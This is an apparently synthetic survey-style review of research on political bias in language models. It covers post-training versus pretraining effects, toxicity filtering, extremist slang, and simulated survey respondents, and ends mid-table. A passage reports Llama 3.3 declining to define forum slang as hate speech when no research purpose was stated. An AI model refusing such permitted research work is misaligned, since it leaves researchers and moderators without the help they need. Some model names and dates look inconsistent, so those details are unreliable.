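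Six of the seven models therefore moved in the direction one might expect from their maker's nationality. If each model had been equally likely to move either way, a result at least this lopsided would occur one time in eight. Two of the six results are doubtful, because GLM's base model behaved unlike the others and may already have learned from example answers, and Mistral's base model put only 0.04% of its probability on the two permitted answers. Without those two, four of five models moved in the expected direction, and a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance three times in eight. A test that also counts the size of each shift gives stronger evidence against chance (p = 0.032 for all seven), but Qwen is the only one of the four Chinese models that ended up clearly favoring China.

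Pretraining may matter too. All seven base models in the study were more favorable to China when Bladon and Bent gave them the scenarios in Chinese, by between 0.06 and 0.81. This is consistent with a Chinese prompt drawing on what the model learned from Chinese text. However, a language model had translated the scenarios in the style of China's state news agency, which may account for some of the difference. On average, post-training didn't significantly increase this effect.

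None of this measures whether models lean left or right, since a company could influence its model's answers about China without changing its answers about taxes. In the closest comparison of left-right lean, Rozado gave 11 political tests to 24 assistants and five base models. The assistants scored left of center on nearly all the tests. The base models scored close to the center, about where random answers would have put them.

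However, Rozado's later study, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), added three methods that let models write freely. The first compared their wording with speeches by Democrats and Republicans in Congress. The second classified the policies they recommended, and the third measured how positively they wrote about politicians and other public figures. By all three methods, base models leaned slightly left and assistants further left. Only the political tests still put the base models near the center.

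### Why base models are hard to question

Base models only continue text, so they often fail to answer the questions on a political test. In Rozado's 2024 study, 42% of the base models' responses were invalid, compared with 11% of the assistants'. Even the responses that seemed valid were often unclear. A human rater agreed with the automatic scoring on 93% of the assistants' responses but only 56% of the base models'. Rozado therefore called the result for base models inconclusive.

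Incoherent answers make a real lean look smaller. Suppose a base model gives the left-leaning answer to 80% of the questions it can follow, but it can follow only half of them and answers the rest at random. It will then give the left-leaning answer 65% of the time:

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%

If post-training only teaches the model to follow every question, the figure will rise from 65% to 80%. The lean will seem to double, from 15 to 30 points above an even split, although the model's opinions have not changed.

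Forcing a model to choose between A and B doesn't fully solve the problem. Qwen's base model put nearly all its probability on those two letters, so its answers were valid. But a model that always chose A, regardless of the scenario, would score exactly 0 after the researchers averaged over both orders of the country names. A model that rated both sides as equally justified would get the same score.

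Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they can't rule out hidden preferences in the base models. They argue that Qwen is the clearest case of post-training creating a preference, because the same test detects a strong one in the finished assistant. That shows the test works on the assistant, but it may still fail on the base model. Researchers could use a fairer method that suits both kinds of model. For example, they could measure the probability each model assigns to matched left-leaning and right-leaning endings to the same news report, which is close to what a base model is trained to do.

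### Could both explanations be right?

The political text in Olmo 3's post-training data leans further left than the pretraining corpora. Ceron and colleagues found that the example answers took significantly stronger positions than the pretraining corpora on five of the eight policies, and the preference data did so on three. Training on this data could plausibly strengthen positions the base model already held.

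Fine-tuning on a small amount of text can shift a model's political lean. Rozado fine-tuned one version of GPT-3.5 on 7.6 million tokens of left-leaning text and another on 6.8 million tokens of right-leaning text, and each moved to the intended side on political tests. Each dataset was roughly a millionth of the size of Dolma 3. But the text was deliberately political, unlike most post-training data. And even if a developer can push a model to the right after pretraining, its original lean may still have come from the web.

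Other work also points to a mixture of causes. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tracked biases through the public versions of Olmo 3 7B. "Deep" bias stayed close to its level in the base model, while "shallow" bias kept growing. Total bias rose from 35.8% after training on example answers to 51.5% at the end of post-training. Political lean may behave differently from these biases, but an earlier comparison with US survey respondents, which *Personality testing of large language models* summarizes, found the most pronounced liberal lean in models trained on human feedback.

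Most of these findings are compatible. Pretraining may give a model its general pattern of positions, while post-training determines how strongly the model states them and sometimes reverses one. This would explain why Olmo 3's base model already resembles its data, why assistants lean further left than base models, and why Qwen changed so much. But the evidence doesn't support Meta's suggestion that web data alone explains the lean, and a study of preferences between countries can't establish that people, rather than data, cause models to lean left.

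### An experiment that could separate them

Researchers could train several base models from scratch on two corpora that differ only in their political documents. One corpus would have two left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, and the other would have equal numbers. Researchers would then post-train one copy of each model in the usual way and another on data with all political material removed. Both copies would learn to answer questions, so researchers would not have to compare an assistant with a base model.

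The table gives the results that four explanations would predict, on an invented scale where 0 is balanced and negative scores lean left.

| Explanation | Left-leaning data, neutral post-training | Balanced data, usual post-training | Left-leaning data, usual post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the data matters | −0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Only post-training matters | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Each adds some lean | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
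| Post-training amplifies the lean in the data | −0.2 | 0 | −0.4 |

The last column, which describes the models that developers release, is the same in every row, so testing more of these models won't settle the question. The explanations differ in the other two columns.

Waight and colleagues ruled out training many large models from scratch because of the cost. Developers already train many tiny models to choose a data mixture, so small models would be affordable, but their answers to political questions may be too erratic to be useful. The researchers would also need a reliable way to find the political documents, and current classifiers make mistakes.

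Part of the experiment would be much cheaper. The Allen Institute for AI has released Olmo 3's base model and post-training data, so a researcher could remove the 2.6% of example answers that lean left or right, filter the preference data in the same way, and repeat only the post-training. If the new assistant leaned much less to the left than the original, the removed data would account for the difference. If it leaned just as far, the cause would have to be the pretraining data or something in post-training that doesn't look political, such as the tone of the example refusals.

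## How well do models handle the language of communities that filters remove?

Removing toxic text before training makes a model less likely to write abuse, but also worse at recognizing it. Models also have trouble with extremist slang. In one test, a large open model from 2024 correctly defined 45% of the terms from a misogynist forum when given only the terms, and 90% when given ten posts that used each term. Both findings concern toxic or extremist language, so they are only indirect evidence about political communities in general.

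### How perplexity works

A text's perplexity depends on the probability that the model gave to each of its n tokens:

perplexity = e^(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Take the sentence "Most people voted early" and treat each word as one token. If a model gives the four words probabilities of 0.05, 0.2, 0.02 and 0.1, the perplexity is about 15, as if the model had been choosing among 15 equally likely words each time. Now replace "people" with "normies", a slang term for conventional people. If the model gives "normies" a probability of 0.0002 and the other numbers stay the same, the perplexity rises to 84. (All these probabilities are invented.)

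One unfamiliar word raises perplexity much less in a longer text. The same substitution in a 100-word post would raise it only from 15 to 16. A model can therefore have low perplexity on a forum's posts while poorly predicting the words that set the forum apart.

### Perplexity on Gab, 4chan and the manosphere

The Allen Institute for AI built a benchmark called Paloma to measure perplexity on 546 kinds of English text and code. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) used it to compare six small models, each with 1 billion parameters and trained on about 150 billion tokens. The models differed only in their training corpus: C4, RefinedWeb, The Pile, Dolma, the English part of mC4 (a corpus related to C4), or RedPajama (an imitation of the first LLaMA's training data). They removed test passages from the training data because a model is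 unusually good at predicting text it has already seen.

The tests include posts from 2006 to 2019 on Gab, 4chan's politics board and the manosphere, a set of message boards and Reddit forums that share a masculinist ideology. Magnusson and colleagues graph these results but don't name a corpus as the worst fit for the three communities. Differences between the communities could partly come from post length, because a short post gives a model few earlier words to work from and is hard to predict whatever its politics.

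On the other kinds of text, the three models trained only on Common Crawl pages (from C4, mC4 and RefinedWeb) did worst. Two of them had perplexities above 10,000 on chat logs from a software help channel, compared with a few tens on most other parts of The Pile. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that these models may have been trained on too little code and other text that isn't ordinary prose, or that the problem may come from applying one set of cleaning filters to a single source.

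The formatting of a text can also affect perplexity more than its meaning does. The chat logs, for example, are full of usernames in angle brackets. One model had a perplexity of 391,171 on academic papers from one collection and 14 on similar papers from another, probably because the papers were prepared differently. High perplexity on 4chan posts could likewise come from post numbers and reply marks.

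One result suggests more directly that filters play a role. As training went on, the C4 model got worse at predicting 65 kinds of text and the mC4 model at 43. In one case, the researchers suspect that mC4's filters had blocked words common in discussions of dating and sexuality. The RefinedWeb model didn't get worse in this way, possibly because its filters had kept more of the relevant pages.

Larger models had lower perplexity on every kind of text, but they didn't predict every word better. On tweets in African American and White-aligned English, a model with 1 billion parameters predicted 32% of the vocabulary better than a model with 7 billion did. On text from 100 large websites, the figure was 8.5%. Larger models may therefore improve less on a community's rare words than their overall scores suggest.

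Few later measurements cover the fringe communities. Soldaini and colleagues used Paloma's Gab, 4chan and manosphere collections to compare ways of formatting forum conversations for Dolma, but published the results only as graphs. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) also used Paloma, but reported results only for its seven standard collections, which exclude those three.

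### Models trained with and without toxicity filters

A direct way to measure a filter's effect is to train one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues did this in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), as part of a series of 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They started from The Pile and a version of C4 made without its word-list filter. They trained some models on text that passed the toxicity classifier Perspective at one of several cutoffs, and others on text that passed a quality classifier.

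The researchers tested recognition by giving every model the same further training on labeled examples of hate speech and offensive posts, so any systematic difference between the models had to come from pretraining. They tested output by giving the models prompts likely to draw out abuse and scoring the continuations with Perspective.

The more toxic text a filter removed, the less abuse the model wrote and the worse it was at recognizing abuse. Models trained with the opposite filter, which removed the least toxic documents, recognized abuse best on every test. Quality filters improved recognition by about 2% but also increased toxic output. Toxic documents had higher quality scores on average than nontoxic ones, which helps explain this result. Books, for example, combine careful prose with swearing and sex.

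The filters also affected how well the models answered questions on unrelated subjects. The table gives the results for C4, relative to the model trained on the unfiltered text.

| Documents removed from C4 | Text kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity score above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic documents | 92% | +1.7% |
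| Lowest quality, mildest cutoff | 91% | +2.5% |
| Lowest quality, strictest cutoff | 46% | +0.7% |

Longpre and colleagues warn that toxicity filters may have hurt question answering simply by shrinking the corpus. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) supports this explanation with a later experiment on a small corpus. Removing the 3.4% of sentences that were toxic or hateful reduced the model's bias and slightly harmed its performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance equally but reduced bias less.

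The toxicity filters probably weakened recognition by removing the relevant examples. The reduced amount of text is a less likely cause, because recognition improved under the strictest quality filter even though that filter removed more than half the corpus.

Developers can also rewrite toxic passages instead of deleting them. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that this made a model much less toxic with almost no effect on its performance on other tasks. Rewriting would preserve a political community's arguments that a filter would delete, but the model would learn them in the rewriting model's words, without the community's own slang.

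### Adding 4chan to the training data

Most assistants go through post-training, so a toxic base model need not become a toxic assistant. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether toxic pretraining data might even help. They trained versions of Olmo-1B (about 1 billion parameters) on a fixed amount of C4 text plus text from 4chan's politics board, raising the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points.

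Their reasoning starts from how models store concepts. Inside a model, a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in a space with many dimensions. A model has more concepts to store than it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues measure a concept's overlap by the largest value of

|vᵢ · vⱼ|

where vᵢ is the concept's direction, vⱼ is the direction of any other concept, and both have length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it shares a line with one of them. If toxicity overlaps with, say, informality, then pushing the model away from toxic language also pushes it away from casual language. In a tiny trial model, a rare pattern overlapped less with others as its share of the training data grew.

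Olmo-1B showed a similar effect. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell toxic from harmless text using only the activity of individual parts of the model. On average, the classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate for the model trained with 25% 4chan text than for the model trained with none. This gain is small, but the model trained with 4chan text also had more parts where the classifier was especially accurate, and those parts are the useful ones for controlling the model's output.

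Li and colleagues then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The simplest was a prompt asking for respectful text. Another, called steering, shifts the activity of 30 selected parts of the model away from the toxic direction as it writes. A third was preference training, a common form of post-training. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on prompts about 13 demographic groups. It also gives perplexity on ordinary web text, calculated from the losses in the paper, to show how much each method damaged the model.

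| Method | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Perplexity, no 4chan | Perplexity, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 13.5 | 13.7 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 13.9 | 14.2 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 15.0 | 15.3 |

Without correction, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained on clean text, but with each correction in the table it was less toxic. Weak steering gave the best trade-off, since strong steering nearly doubled perplexity. When the 4chan share exceeded 10%, toxicity under steering rose again but stayed below that of the steered clean model.

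These models are very small by current standards, and their largest training set had 25.7 billion tokens, less than half a percent of Dolma 3. Li and colleagues say that developers should find the best share for their own models by experiment. They also didn't train another model with a comparable amount of polite forum text for comparison. Text from 4chan is informal, argumentative and full of slang as well as toxic, and any of these qualities might have contributed to the result.

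### Toxicity is a poor measure of politics

Li and colleagues treat 4chan as almost completely toxic, but other political platforms contain plenty of mild text. *Comparing the Language of QAnon-related content on Parler, Gab, and Twitter* (Šipka, Hannák and Urman, 2021) cites earlier research that gave 90% of Gab posts a toxicity score below 0.7. A filter with that cutoff would keep those posts if it scored each one separately. So an experiment that removes toxic text doesn't show what happens when a model gets no text from a right-wing platform.

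Toxicity scores can also depend on how people use a platform. Šipka and colleagues collected posts with the hashtag #QAnon, the name of a pro-Trump conspiracy theory, from the five weeks around the attack on the Capitol. Parler's posts had the highest average toxicity, largely because of how its users added hashtags. The average Parler post had 39, compared with fewer than five on Twitter.

The hashtag's meaning also varied by platform. Discussion on Twitter centered on QAnon and was critical of it, while Parler users added the tag to support Donald Trump and posts on Gab were more conspiratorial. A model trained mostly on the Twitter posts could learn what critics of QAnon say and still misread a Parler user who used the tag to support Trump.

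### Defining extremist slang

de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, tested whether models understand the slang of two extremist forums. One was Stormfront and the other was Incels, a misogynist forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. The researchers collected 19.4 million posts, used a program to find words that might be typical of each forum, and had sociologists who study these groups decide which words really were.

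Seven open models were then tested on the same decision. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront. Part of the Incels score came from easy cases, because the forum keeps building new words from the same pieces, such as "-cel" and "-maxx". Without those words, the Incels score fell to 71.0%.

Llama 3.3 also had to define the terms, and experts judged its definitions. For Incels, the share of correct definitions rose from 44.7% with no context to 90.3% with ten example posts. For Stormfront, it reached only 73.5% with ten posts, little better than with one. Many Stormfront terms are acronyms or symbols, whose meaning a reader can't work out from context. The model expanded the Ku Klux Klan acronym KLASP as "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount", but it stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle".

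Some mistakes reversed the mood of a post. On Incels, "roping" means suicide, but the model translated it as forming romantic relationships. A moderator who relied on that translation would miss a warning sign.

de Kock and colleagues argue that toxicity filters help explain such failures, but they didn't compare models trained with and without filters. They do show that more text from the forums helps. When they continued the pretraining of a smaller model on about 9 million posts from each forum, it became better at detecting radical content, by up to 5.2 points of F1. It improved even though the test texts were mostly jihadist and alt-right, and so came partly from a quite different ideology.

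Whether filtering leaves a lasting gap may depend on what it removes. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering out text related to biological weapons, suggests that filtering can durably remove facts, but that toxic data can help with tendencies such as rudeness, which don't require precise knowledge. The meaning of an acronym is a fact, so filtering might durably remove it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed medical text from pretraining data and found that filtering became more effective as models grew. The largest filtered models handled medical text about as well as unfiltered models trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power.

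Larger models may help more with political slang than they did with medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford set out to remove the whole subject of medicine, whereas a toxicity filter leaves in place many of a forum's milder posts, along with news articles and glossaries that explain its slang.

### Newer models and coded language

Tests of newer models cover parts of the problem. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that two models could reliably infer people's political alignment from their posts, even when the subject wasn't openly political. The models' confidence was higher when posts contained politically charged words, including cultural references such as Taylor Swift and Tesla. This task requires learning which words each side tends to use, which is easier than interpreting what a particular writer means by them.

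*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested whether several models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, could tell if Chinese customer reviews contained coded language. DeepSeek had the best overall score. Gemini found the most coded reviews but also wrongly flagged more ordinary ones. The reviews weren't political, but in a political forum the same error could lead a model to mistake a plain complaint for coded language.

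There is less evidence on figurative language. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which GPT-4o often misinterpreted hateful metaphors. No recent study seems to have tested models specifically on irony in political forums, although irony may determine whether a post on 4chan or a left-wing meme page supports an idea or mocks it. All these models are about a year old or older, and the best current ones may do better.

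### Do models mistake dissent for abuse?

Apparently nobody has directly tested whether models confuse unpopular political opinions with abuse. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested a related problem, whether models recognize when members of a group use a slur for themselves in a friendly way. It used 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post.

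Chance and Chang compared four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, with four content moderation systems. None reliably agreed with the community's judgment, and all did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed. Being built for moderation made little difference. Adding definitions of friendly and hostile use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. In the test of extremist slang, however, example posts greatly improved the models' definitions. Examples may help a model learn what a word means, but it needs more than a definition to judge a speaker's intention.

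The comparison puts some of the moderation systems at a slight disadvantage. Three of them had no way to label a slur as friendly or hostile, so Chance and Chang counted any post that a system flagged as one it had classified as hostile. A system might have flagged a friendly post for some other reason, such as sexual content.

Researchers could adapt this design to political opinions by writing pairs of posts that argue for opposite policies, for example on immigration or policing, in equally polite or equally rude language. They could then count how often a model flags the posts on each side. If it flagged polite posts for one side more often than polite posts for the other, it would be treating an opinion as abuse.

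### Understanding a view without repeating it

Perplexity doesn't distinguish the ability to explain what a forum's members mean, without sharing their views, from the ability to repeat their slogans without understanding them. A model with low perplexity on Gab posts predicts their text well, which would help it both to interpret such posts and to write more of them.

Tests that count every refusal as a wrong answer can underestimate how well a model understands a community's language. In a few cases, Llama 3.3 declined to define a Stormfront or Incels term on the grounds that it was hate speech, mainly when the prompt didn't mention a research purpose. The model may have learned the term's meaning in pretraining and learned to refuse in post-training.

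The 4chan experiment suggests that developers can keep the knowledge while suppressing the behavior, at least for toxicity. Political views may be harder to separate from knowledge. Feng and colleagues found that adding partisan text changed both a model's political positions and its ability to detect hate speech. A developer who added a million posts from an anti-immigration forum might get a model that understands the forum's members better but also leans further toward their views. Researchers could test this by training a model with and without the posts, then comparing how well each version explains new posts from the forum and how each answers questions about immigration.

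## How accurately do models represent people of different political views?

In most tests, models predict the survey answers of Republicans and conservatives less accurately than those of Democrats and liberals, though some models do the reverse. They also portray the members of each party as more alike than they are. Missing training text may contribute to both errors, but researchers have reduced them considerably by changing the prompt or describing each person in more detail.

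### How to compare a model's answers with a group's

Suppose a survey asks how much people trust the police. The table gives one group's answers and those of two models, all invented.

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Model A | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Model B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A common measure, the Wasserstein distance, counts how many steps along the scale the answers would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. To calculate it, add up each row's shares from left to right and sum the differences between the running totals:

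- Model A: |0.40 − 0.25| + |0.70 − 0.50| + |0.90 − 0.75| = 0.50
- Model B: |0.40 − 1| + |0.70 − 1| + |0.90 − 1| = 1.00

With four options, the largest possible distance is 3. Dividing each model's distance by 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives its alignment score, which is 0.83 for model A and 0.67 for model B. Model A scores higher even though it spreads its answers evenly across the options, which gives no information about the group.

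Other studies measure how often a model correctly predicts individuals' answers. By that measure, model B scores higher, at 40% to 25%. Even a model that reproduced the group's distribution exactly, but assigned the answers to people at random, would be right only 30% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²). A model can therefore score higher on individual accuracy by predicting the same answer for everyone in a group.

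### The first studies

The alignment score comes from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 questions from Pew surveys and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. The table gives the scores of an OpenAI base model and a later, post-trained model.

| Group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
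|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The base model's answers were closest to those of moderates, and the post-trained model's were closest to those of liberals. The post-trained model also matched every group less closely than the base model did because, like model B, it put more than 99% of its probability on one answer for most questions. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which exaggerates even Democrats' approval of him.

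The base models' higher scores don't prove that they represented people's views more accurately. The small base model ada scored higher than davinci for all five groups, possibly because its answers were more evenly spread, like model A's.

Santurkar and colleagues then told the models to answer as members of particular groups, such as Republicans. This moved most models' answers somewhat closer to that group's answers, but the answers still matched some groups better than others.

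Argyle and colleagues (2023), in *Out of One, Many*, gave a model short backstories based on people's demographics and had it answer as those people to predict their votes. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, explain that the 2023 study measured success by the correlation between predicted and actual votes. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) quotes the 2023 study's conclusion that models can "accurately emulate response distributions from a wide variety of human subgroups." The result encouraged many researchers to use simulated respondents. But most Americans who identify with a party vote for its candidates, so a model can predict their votes from little more than their party.

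### Are the errors larger for conservatives?

A recent test of three models found larger errors for Republicans in all of them. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, gave the models six facts about each of 340 Americans, including party, age and education. The models then predicted, on a five-point scale, how strongly each person agreed that vaccines are safe. The table gives the average error in points on that scale.

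| Model | Error for Democrats | Error for Republicans | Average shift in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.67 toward agreement |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 1.62 | 0.56 toward disagreement |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.58 | 1.23 | close to zero |

Claude predicted that 34% of respondents would disagree that vaccines are safe, when only 4% did. Since its errors were largest for Republicans, it probably exaggerated their opposition to vaccines. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree. A simple statistical model given the same six facts had smaller average errors on this question than all three language models, though it had learned from other respondents' answers.

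Errors on this question were also larger for less educated people. Age mattered more on a second question, about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety. All three models did worst on that question for people aged 56 and over. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) tested a different task, simulating whom people know, and found that models underestimated how much contact people aged 75 or older had with Republicans.

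A larger study, *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026), covered 84 policy questions but tested only one model, the older GPT-4o-mini. The model estimated how groups defined by ideology, race and gender would answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, its estimate of a group's average opinion was off by 0.147 on average. The error was 0.046 larger for conservatives than for moderates and 0.065 larger for the very conservative, but only about 0.01 larger for either liberal group. It was almost the same across race and gender.

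Other results show the opposite pattern. On abortion, *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3 were less accurate for Republicans and conservatives, while GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 were less accurate for Democrats and liberals. In Germany, *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) compared a model's voting advice with recommendations based on experts' ratings of the parties. The model recommended the far-left party Die Linke to fewer than 2% of voters, far too few. Its advice matched the expert-based recommendations especially well for voters of the far-right AfD.

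### Digital twins of real people

A digital twin is a simulation of one person, based on what that person has told researchers. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, mostly about personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then gave 1,784 of the same people new studies with 164 measured outcomes and compared their answers with the twins' answers.

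The twins hardly improved on much simpler simulations that used only demographics. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.746 for the demographic simulations and 0.629 for random answers. The twins were somewhat better at telling people apart, with an average correlation with people of 0.20, against 0.15 for the demographic simulations. Correlations were lower on political questions. Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

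A second study got better results with different information. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and also surveyed them. Each participant's AI twin then had to predict that person's answers to other questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The paper's current version uses Claude Opus 5.5.

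| | Demographics only | Interview and surveys | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% (own answers two weeks later) |
| Gap between best- and worst-predicted ideological groups | 7.9 points | 5.2 points | 5.2 points |
| Gap between education groups | 6.9 points | 2.7 points | 3.5 points |
| Average correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
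| Spread of answers, relative to participants | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |

With demographics alone, the model did little better than always choosing the most common answer, which was right 59.3% of the time. The interviews and surveys closed most of the gap between that accuracy and people's own consistency. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Park and colleagues' interviewer asked people directly about their political views, and their surveys included other attitude questions, while the earlier twins predicted answers on subjects less closely related to what people had told the researchers.

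The remaining gap in accuracy between ideological groups was no larger than the gap in how consistently real people in those groups answered. If members of one group change their answers more often within two weeks, no model can predict that group's answers as well as it predicts the others'.

### People who break with their party

A model that knows someone is a Republican can infer much more about the average Republican than about that person. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) tested whether models exaggerate the link between party and opinion. It gave three models people's demographics, party and ideology, then compared the simulated answers with real answers from three US surveys.

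Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in real survey answers. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated in the simulations as in the surveys. The simulations therefore included too few people like Republicans who support climate regulation or Democrats who want lower taxes. GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest commercial model in the test, exaggerated these patterns most.

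Making the models answer more randomly weakened the correlations, but it also made the simulations much less likely than real people to repeat their answers. Real people mostly give the same answers when researchers ask again ten days later. A person who disagrees with their party on guns, for example, usually keeps that opinion, so random variation is a poor way to simulate such disagreement.

Kumagae and Kaneko looked for real people whose combination of answers no simulated respondent closely matched. For each real respondent, they measured the distance to the most similar simulated respondent across 100 questions. They took the 95th percentile of these distances, to focus on the people the simulation matched worst, and divided it by the same figure for distances between real respondents. A score of 1 means the simulation covers people as well as another human sample would.

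On a 2024 US election survey, six models scored between 1.28 and 1.37, where lower is better. Drawing each answer independently from the real distribution scored 1.25, and a statistical model that also reproduced correlations between pairs of questions scored 1.09. Both methods had the advantage of using the real respondents' answers, but independent draws give each simulated person such an incoherent mix of answers that a language model ought to do better. Some larger models, or the same models with more reasoning, came close to 1.25 or beat it.

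The evidence on moderates is mixed. Peng and colleagues found higher accuracy for them, and Gong and colleagues' model estimated average opinion most accurately for moderates. But the three models that predicted views on vaccines almost never chose "neither agree nor disagree", although a quarter of respondents did, and one of the models was least accurate for independents. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) simulated South Korea's 2017 presidential election and gave the centrist candidate Ahn Cheol-soo 0.9% of the vote, although he had received 21.4%. A model can correctly place moderates between left and right on average while giving few of them a centrist answer.

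### Supreme Court cases in corpora, models and surveys

A model's opinions may match its training data even when they differ from the public's. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, using 32 US Supreme Court cases on issues such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. An existing survey of at least 1,500 Americans per case showed what share of the public, of Democrats and of Republicans agreed with the Court.

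The researchers searched five corpora (Dolma, RedPajama, C4, The Pile and OSCAR, another web corpus) for documents containing keywords for each case. Dolma supplied between 57 and 2,005 documents per case. Llama-3-70B rated each document from 1 (strongly against the Court's decision) to 5 (strongly supportive), and the researchers converted the average rating into a probability of support. They then asked eight post-trained models for their view of each case 30 times, varying the wording and the order of the options, and calculated correlations across the 32 cases.

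Two OLMo assistants had correlations of 0.63 and 0.57 with Dolma, the corpus their base model was trained on, but no significant correlation with the public, Democrats or Republicans. Both assistants and GPT-4o correlated significantly more strongly with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR than with the surveyed groups, according to a Williams test, which compares two correlations that involve the same model.

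The other models gave less clear results. Llama-3-70B correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama and 0.48 with Democrats, a difference that could be due to chance. T0, an older model, correlated significantly only with the general public. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not correlate significantly with Dolma, RedPajama or OSCAR.

Text can differ from public opinion, as it does on *Baze v. Rees*, in which the Supreme Court allowed execution by lethal injection. About 79% of the public agreed with the decision, including 71% of Democrats, but the documents in Dolma had an average rating of 2.25, slightly against it. People who campaign against the death penalty probably write more about lethal injection than people who accept it.

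The finding fits the close match between corpora and models on Ceron and colleagues' eight policies, and adds a comparison with real people. But it has several weaknesses:

- With only 32 cases, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.63 runs from about 0.36 to 0.80.
- As with Ceron and colleagues' correlations, a close match doesn't tie a model to its own corpus.
- Llama-3-70B both rated the documents and was one of the models tested. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a human annotator's, so many individual ratings differed.
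- Some scores may point the wrong way. The example prompt in the paper asks whether a document supports letting governments ban handguns, but the Court had ruled against such a ban. If the models' answers had the same reversal and the survey data did not, models would look too close to the corpora and too far from the public.

Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation with post-training data either. This is weak evidence against an effect of post-training, because the two datasets they searched had relevant documents for only 15 and 10 of the cases. They also asked the models for their own opinions, not what Republicans or Democrats think. The study therefore can't show whether a model whose opinions match those in its corpus could still predict what either party's supporters believe.

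### Adding partisan tweets and survey answers

If a model represents a group badly because it has seen too little of the group's text, training it on more of that text should help. In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) further trained one copy of GPT-2 on 4.76 million tweets by Democrats and another on the same number by Republicans. Each copy completed phrases such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times, and a classifier scored the completions as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers used these scores to predict whether Democrats or Republicans would rate each of 30 people and groups more highly in a 2020 survey. The table gives the best result for each method.

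| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Always answering "Democrats" | 70% |
| Ordinary GPT-2, prompted to write as a Democrat or Republican | 77% |
| GPT-2 design trained only on the tweets | 91% |
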